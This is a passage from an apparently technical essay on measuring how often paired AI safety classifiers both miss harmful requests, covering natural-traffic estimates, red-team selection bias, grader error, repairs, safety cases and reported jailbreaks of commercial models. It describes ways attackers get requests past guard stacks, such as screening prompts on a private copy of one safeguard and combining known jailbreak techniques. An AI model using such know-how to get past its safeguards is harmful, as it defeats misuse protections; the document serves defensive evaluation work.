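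Young does not report joint miss rates, but at least seven of the ten guards gave a wrong or unusable answer on 291 of the 1,445 prompts. Seven guards form 21 of the 45 possible pairs, so the average pair must have failed together on at least 9% of all prompts.

Guard models' scores can also fall without an attack. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested guard models on records of AI agents using tools over many steps. Developers had trained many of these models on single prompts or short conversations. Most of the guards did much worse than general-purpose language models, and ShieldGemma caught fewer than 10% of the unsafe records. A company that adds agents to its chatbot may therefore need a new reliability estimate even if nobody is attacking it.

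### What the natural estimate can support

Natural traffic is the right place to measure false alarms. People with harmless requests have no reason to make them look harmful, so their requests rarely change in response to the safeguards. Measuring false alarms also takes much less work than counting joint misses, because reviewers need to read only the blocked requests. If 30,000 requests include 29,700 harmless ones and the safeguards block 0.5% of those, the margin of error on that rate is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The same sample contains only 300 harmful requests from which to estimate joint misses.

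The estimate also applies to accidental harm, such as an agent deleting the wrong database because it misunderstood an instruction. Nobody chose that action to get past the safeguards, so a sample of the agent's ordinary work is reasonably representative. The mix of actions may still change as the product gains new users or features, and Bishop and Povyakalo's factor S scales the bound to allow for this. If no type of action becomes more than three times as common as in the sample, a 1% bound on the probability of failure rises to at most 3%.

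The estimate also covers unsophisticated misuse that resembles the misuse in the sample. Many people state a harmful request plainly and give up when the system refuses, and the natural joint miss rate predicts how many of their requests will get through. In the two-class example, a service that receives a million requests a day, 1% of them harmful, should expect about 26 joint misses a day, which helps in deciding how many human reviewers to hire. The estimate stops covering this kind of misuse once someone publishes a working jailbreak, because people with no skill can then copy inputs that were not in the sample.

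The natural rate also sets a minimum for a capable attacker's success rate, because the attacker can always send ordinary harmful requests and may find something better. If 26 of 10,000 natural harmful requests get past both safeguards, the company can be 95% confident that such an attacker would succeed with at least 0.18% of requests. If even 0.18% is too high, the company can reject the pair of safeguards on that basis alone. A low natural rate is not enough to justify accepting the pair, because the attacker's rate could be far higher.

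## What can red-team results add to a reliability claim?

Red teams measure how safeguards fail under attack, which natural traffic cannot show, but a red team's success rate is not the rate at which safeguards fail in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that the first generation of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The 4.4% is a share of attacks, most of which worked on the unguarded model, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary harmful requests get through.

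Someone who knows how the red team chose its inputs can correct for the choice. If the team sends input x with probability R(x), each joint miss on x should count Q(x)/R(x) times. In the two-class example's red-team mix, with 80% hard requests and a joint miss rate of 20%, each miss on a hard request counts 0.01/0.8 = 1/80 times and each miss on an easy one 0.99/0.2 = 4.95 times. The corrected rate is

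0.8 × 0.25 / 80 + 0.2 × 0.0001 × 4.95 ≈ 0.0026,

which is the natural rate of 0.26%. Human red teamers can seldom supply R(x), because they try ideas, drop the unpromising ones and write up what worked. If they hand over 50 prompts that beat the stack, the success rate on those prompts is 100% however good the stack is.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of attacks matters. They built attacks by combining techniques from a set of 67 known ones and sent them to commercial models through the companies' own interfaces, so each attack met whatever safeguards the company runs there. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer picked another 500. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful goals in one of five areas, such as biological weapons.

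| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |

With the same techniques and the same models, the expert's share of successes was 12 times the random share for Grok and 26 times for Gemini. Neither share measures how often Grok or Gemini fails for ordinary users.

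Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate is an estimate of something, and that researchers often fail to say of what. To pin it down, they have to state what counts as success, which harmful goals they drew from, and what the attacker could see and do. The grader that decides whether an attack worked adds its own errors. If the true success rate is α, the grader recognizes a share TPR of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share FPR of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is

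TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The automated graders that Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. At those error rates, a true joint miss rate of 0.26% would be measured as about 2.5%, nearly all of it grading mistakes, and a true rate of 25% on hard requests would be measured as 21%. An attack that multiplies the joint miss rate by 96 would therefore appear to multiply it by about eight. A grader can be accurate enough for red-team results but too inaccurate for natural traffic.

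### Inputs kept because they beat one safeguard

Selection also distorts comparisons between safeguards. On 10,000 natural harmful requests, safeguards A and B from the two-class example each miss 149, including 26 that both miss. If a red team works only on A, keeps the 149 requests that A missed, and then runs B on them, A misses all 149 and B misses 26, or 17%. B then looks nearly six times as good, although the two miss equally many of the original requests. If the team had worked on B instead, A would have looked better by the same margin.

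*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that when items in language-understanding tests were chosen because they defeated one model, scores fell for models generally but disproportionately for that one. The ranking of models could also change with the model used to filter out easy items in a related method.

One remedy is symmetric selection, in which the team keeps every request that got past at least one safeguard. This gives 149 + 149 − 26 = 272 requests, and each safeguard misses 55% of them. The comparison between A and B is then fair, but the joint miss rate on this set is 9.6%, or 37 times the natural rate, so it can't be used as a rate for ordinary use.

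The other remedy is to test with fresh inputs. The team uses the kept requests only to work out what makes a request hard, then writes new ones of that kind and sends them to both safeguards. In the example, each safeguard would miss about half of the new requests. Timm and colleagues retested promising attacks in this way. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight goals in an area, and then on at least half of 24 new goals. Of a thousand attacks that really work on a quarter of goals, about 114 would pass the first test by luck and seem to work at least half the time. On average, fewer than one of those would also pass the second test.

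Selecting requests that beat a safeguard also selects for labeling mistakes. Phang and colleagues found that the filtering method picked too many items on which human annotators disagreed. Suppose 1% of the requests labeled harmful are really harmless, and both safeguards correctly let them through. About 40% of A's apparent misses would then be labeling errors, and so would about 80% of the apparent joint misses, because every mislabeled request gets past both safeguards. Rechecking the labels on requests that beat both safeguards takes little work, and without it the joint miss rate could mostly reflect labeling errors.

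### What a repair changes

Companies usually fix what a red team finds, so figures from before the fix no longer describe the current system. Popov and Littlewood modeled how such repairs affect pairs of programs. In their basic model, testers notice every failure in a set of tests T, and developers completely remove each one's cause without adding new faults. Let ξ(x, T) be the chance that a program still fails on input x after these repairs, and let ζ(x) be the average of ξ(x, T) over the test sets the testers might have used. Repairs only remove failures, so ζ(x) is never higher than the original difficulty θ(x).

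If two programs undergo separately chosen tests, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)², as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. If they share one set of tests, the probability is the average of ξ(x, T)² over test sets, which is

ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)).

Shared tests add a variance just as a shared base model does, because when they overlook an input, they overlook it for both programs.

For safeguards, a red team's findings serve as the tests, and retraining is the repair. Suppose the hard requests in the two-class example come in ten equally common styles of wording, a red-team campaign covers five of them at random, and retraining eliminates all misses in those five.

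| Repair | Each safeguard misses, on hard requests | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| One campaign, used to repair both | 25% | 12.5% |
| Two campaigns, one for each safeguard | 25% | 6.25% |
| Two campaigns, both used to repair both | 12.5% | 6.25% |

A shared campaign still helps, but it leaves twice the joint miss rate of two separate ones. Once a company has paid for both separate campaigns, pooling their findings still makes sense. Pooling makes the two safeguards' remaining failures more alike, but the joint miss rate stays at 6.25% and each safeguard improves individually. Popov and Littlewood likewise favor running all the tests on both programs when tests are expensive to create and cheap to run, as is roughly true of red-team findings.

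An attacker who finds a style that neither campaign covered can still get a quarter of requests past both safeguards, whichever row of the table applies. The red team's retest would not reveal this, because it would show no misses on the styles it had covered. In July 2026, Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique, the one that had prompted US export controls, "in over 99% of cases". The figure is good evidence that the repair worked on that technique, but it can't be applied to others.

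Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, is a little more optimistic about shared tests. He counts faults instead of inputs and asks what share β of one program's faults the other program also has. If both programs lose their faults in the same order, β stays about the same on average. If at least one loses them in random order, β shrinks in proportion to the faults that remain. When testing removes nine-tenths of the faults, a β of 10% stays at 10% in the first case and falls to 1% in the second. The order matters a great deal because, for very reliable programs, β is roughly the chance that the second program fails when the first one does.

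These results assume that testers are no more likely to find common mistakes than rare ones. If testers find the rare ones first, the remaining faults are those most developers make, and β can rise. This could happen if a red team focuses on weaknesses specific to one classifier, because the weaknesses both classifiers share would remain.

Both models leave out the damage a repair can do. Retraining a classifier to catch one kind of request can make it miss another, so after each repair a company needs a new natural sample as well as a new attack.

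### Naming the attacker and the budget

A company can use both kinds of evidence in a reliability claim if it reports them separately. For the two-class pair, it might report the natural joint miss rate of 0.26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17% to 0.38% if it sampled 10,000 harmful requests. It would then add the result for a specified type of attacker with a stated budget, such as the 85% chance that someone who screens requests on a private copy of A gets at least one of ten past the stack. It would also report how long expert testers took to defeat the assembled stack.

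Each figure depends on different decisions. If the company suspends accounts after two requests instead of ten, the screening attacker's chance of success falls from 85% to 32%, while the natural joint miss rate doesn't change. Publishing safeguard A's weights wouldn't change the natural rate either, but it would make the screening attack possible.

The effort needed to break a set of safeguards is easy to misreport because many testers never succeed. Suppose four of ten testers break the safeguards, after 5, 10, 20 and 30 hours, and the other six give up after 40 hours each. The successful testers took about 16 hours on average. Dividing all ten testers' 305 hours by the four breaks gives about 76 hours per break, which is the better estimate if the chance of success per hour is roughly constant.

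*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a protocol that collects most of what such a report needs. Red teamers look for one technique that works on eight harmful queries against the defended model. An answer succeeds if it earns at least half the score that a model without safeguards would get. Participants report their own development time, and the total number of red-teaming queries includes only those from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers. This cutoff excludes people who use their access for other purposes, but it would also exclude an attacker skilled enough to rarely trigger the classifiers.

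Recent system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, report some results for the whole stack. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 covers internal and external red teaming of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and reports that Fable 5 scores about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect such tasks and hand them to Opus 4.8. The card for Fable 5.1 states that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". A reader would need to know who looked, with what access and for how long to turn that statement into a reliability claim.

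In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how little skill they require, and how easily an attacker can obtain them. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero on the last measure, and a public one gets the full score. An estimate of the effort needed to find a jailbreak can therefore become obsolete as soon as someone posts the technique. The draft also allows a higher rating for jailbreaks that are worse in combination with other open findings, which would suit two techniques that each defeat a different safeguard.

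### From hours of red teaming to a risk estimate

None of these figures gives the probability of serious harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate that probability from such figures. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who want an AI assistant's help in causing large-scale harm.

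Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone trying to misuse the assistant would need to ask. Red teamers then try to get the safeguarded assistant to answer them, and each red teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Red teamers learn when they would have been banned, but the developer leaves their accounts open and adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team has measured.

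The resulting curves give E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. If a novice with an unrestricted assistant would make Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The model assumes that the novice is then equally far along:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after t days without and with safeguards. Safeguards in this model delay a novice, and they reduce risk because some people give up. If a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a success and f(t) the distribution of how long people persist, the yearly risk is

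a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt.

Subtracting the risk that would exist without any assistant gives the assistant's contribution.

This can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose novices make 50 attempts a year, each attempt takes 100 requests at five a day, and a novice who finishes has a 10% chance of success. If 30% of novices would persist for the necessary 20 days, an assistant without safeguards leads to an expected 1.5 successes a year. Safeguards that add a day to each request lengthen the work to 120 days, and if only 2% persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.1. But suppose a novice can instead spend 40 days finding a universal jailbreak, after which every request works. The whole attempt then takes 60 days, and if 8% persist that long, the expected number is 0.4. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, the expected number returns to 1.5.

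In Clymer and colleagues' plan, red teaming continues after release, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning. In their simulation, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so responding within a month is quick enough. They call the uplift calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they say the argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause great harm.

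The estimate depends on the red team being at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues treat as a separate claim that individual red teamers are, on average, more competent than novices, equally well resourced and properly motivated. In their account, the developer supports this claim by hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them for success and barring them from owning shares in the company. The developer also avoids training on the red team's queries, apart from routine patching, so that the safeguards don't become unusually good at stopping these people.

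That claim compares individuals, though, and many people can attack a released model. If every tester and every outsider has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month, a red team of 20 has an 18% chance of finding one, while 2,000 outsiders are practically certain to. Outsiders could still find one first even if each were considerably less skilled than a tester, and a novice needs only to read what they post. Pre-release results therefore can't replace looking for jailbreaks after release. In the safety case, the red team searches the internet and black markets for them, and the developer pays outsiders who report them.

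### What a failed attack shows

When a red team fails to break a system's safeguards, the result may show only that this particular team failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that results vary with who the red teamers are, their instructions and the number of attack rounds.

Anthropic said that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, according to XOOMAR. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, says that someone got around the model's cybersecurity restrictions within days. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied an early claim of this kind was a real jailbreak. But by July, Anthropic had added the classifier against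 the technique behind the export controls. In the week of July 13, Timm and colleagues tried their 1,500 attacks and found no universal jailbreak. These results are consistent, since a technique can get around one restriction without being universal.

A red team's failure to break a stack of safeguards is evidence that the stack is strong to the extent that the same team would have broken a weaker one. Suppose a stack is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the team breaks strong stacks 5% of the time. If it breaks weak ones 80% of the time, its failure lowers the probability that the stack is weak from 50% to 17%. If it breaks weak ones only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 46%. A company can measure how often the team breaks weak stacks by having it attack an older version of the stack, or one with a known hole, without telling the team which version it is attacking.

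The leaderboard contains a rough check of this kind. The attacks that failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol included hundreds that worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so bad attacks alone don't explain the failures. None of 1,000 random combinations succeeded, which implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of all such combinations would succeed.

That test is stricter than it sounds. If the graders' average error rates applied to every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of goals before the graders could be expected to record 75%, so one that works on 80% would probably not count. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which they expect to do better against the most robust systems. The reply to the sceptic therefore justifies a claim only about attackers who use known techniques without adapting them. To make a claim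 about adaptive attackers, the company needs a team that adapts and evidence that this team can break a vulnerable stack.
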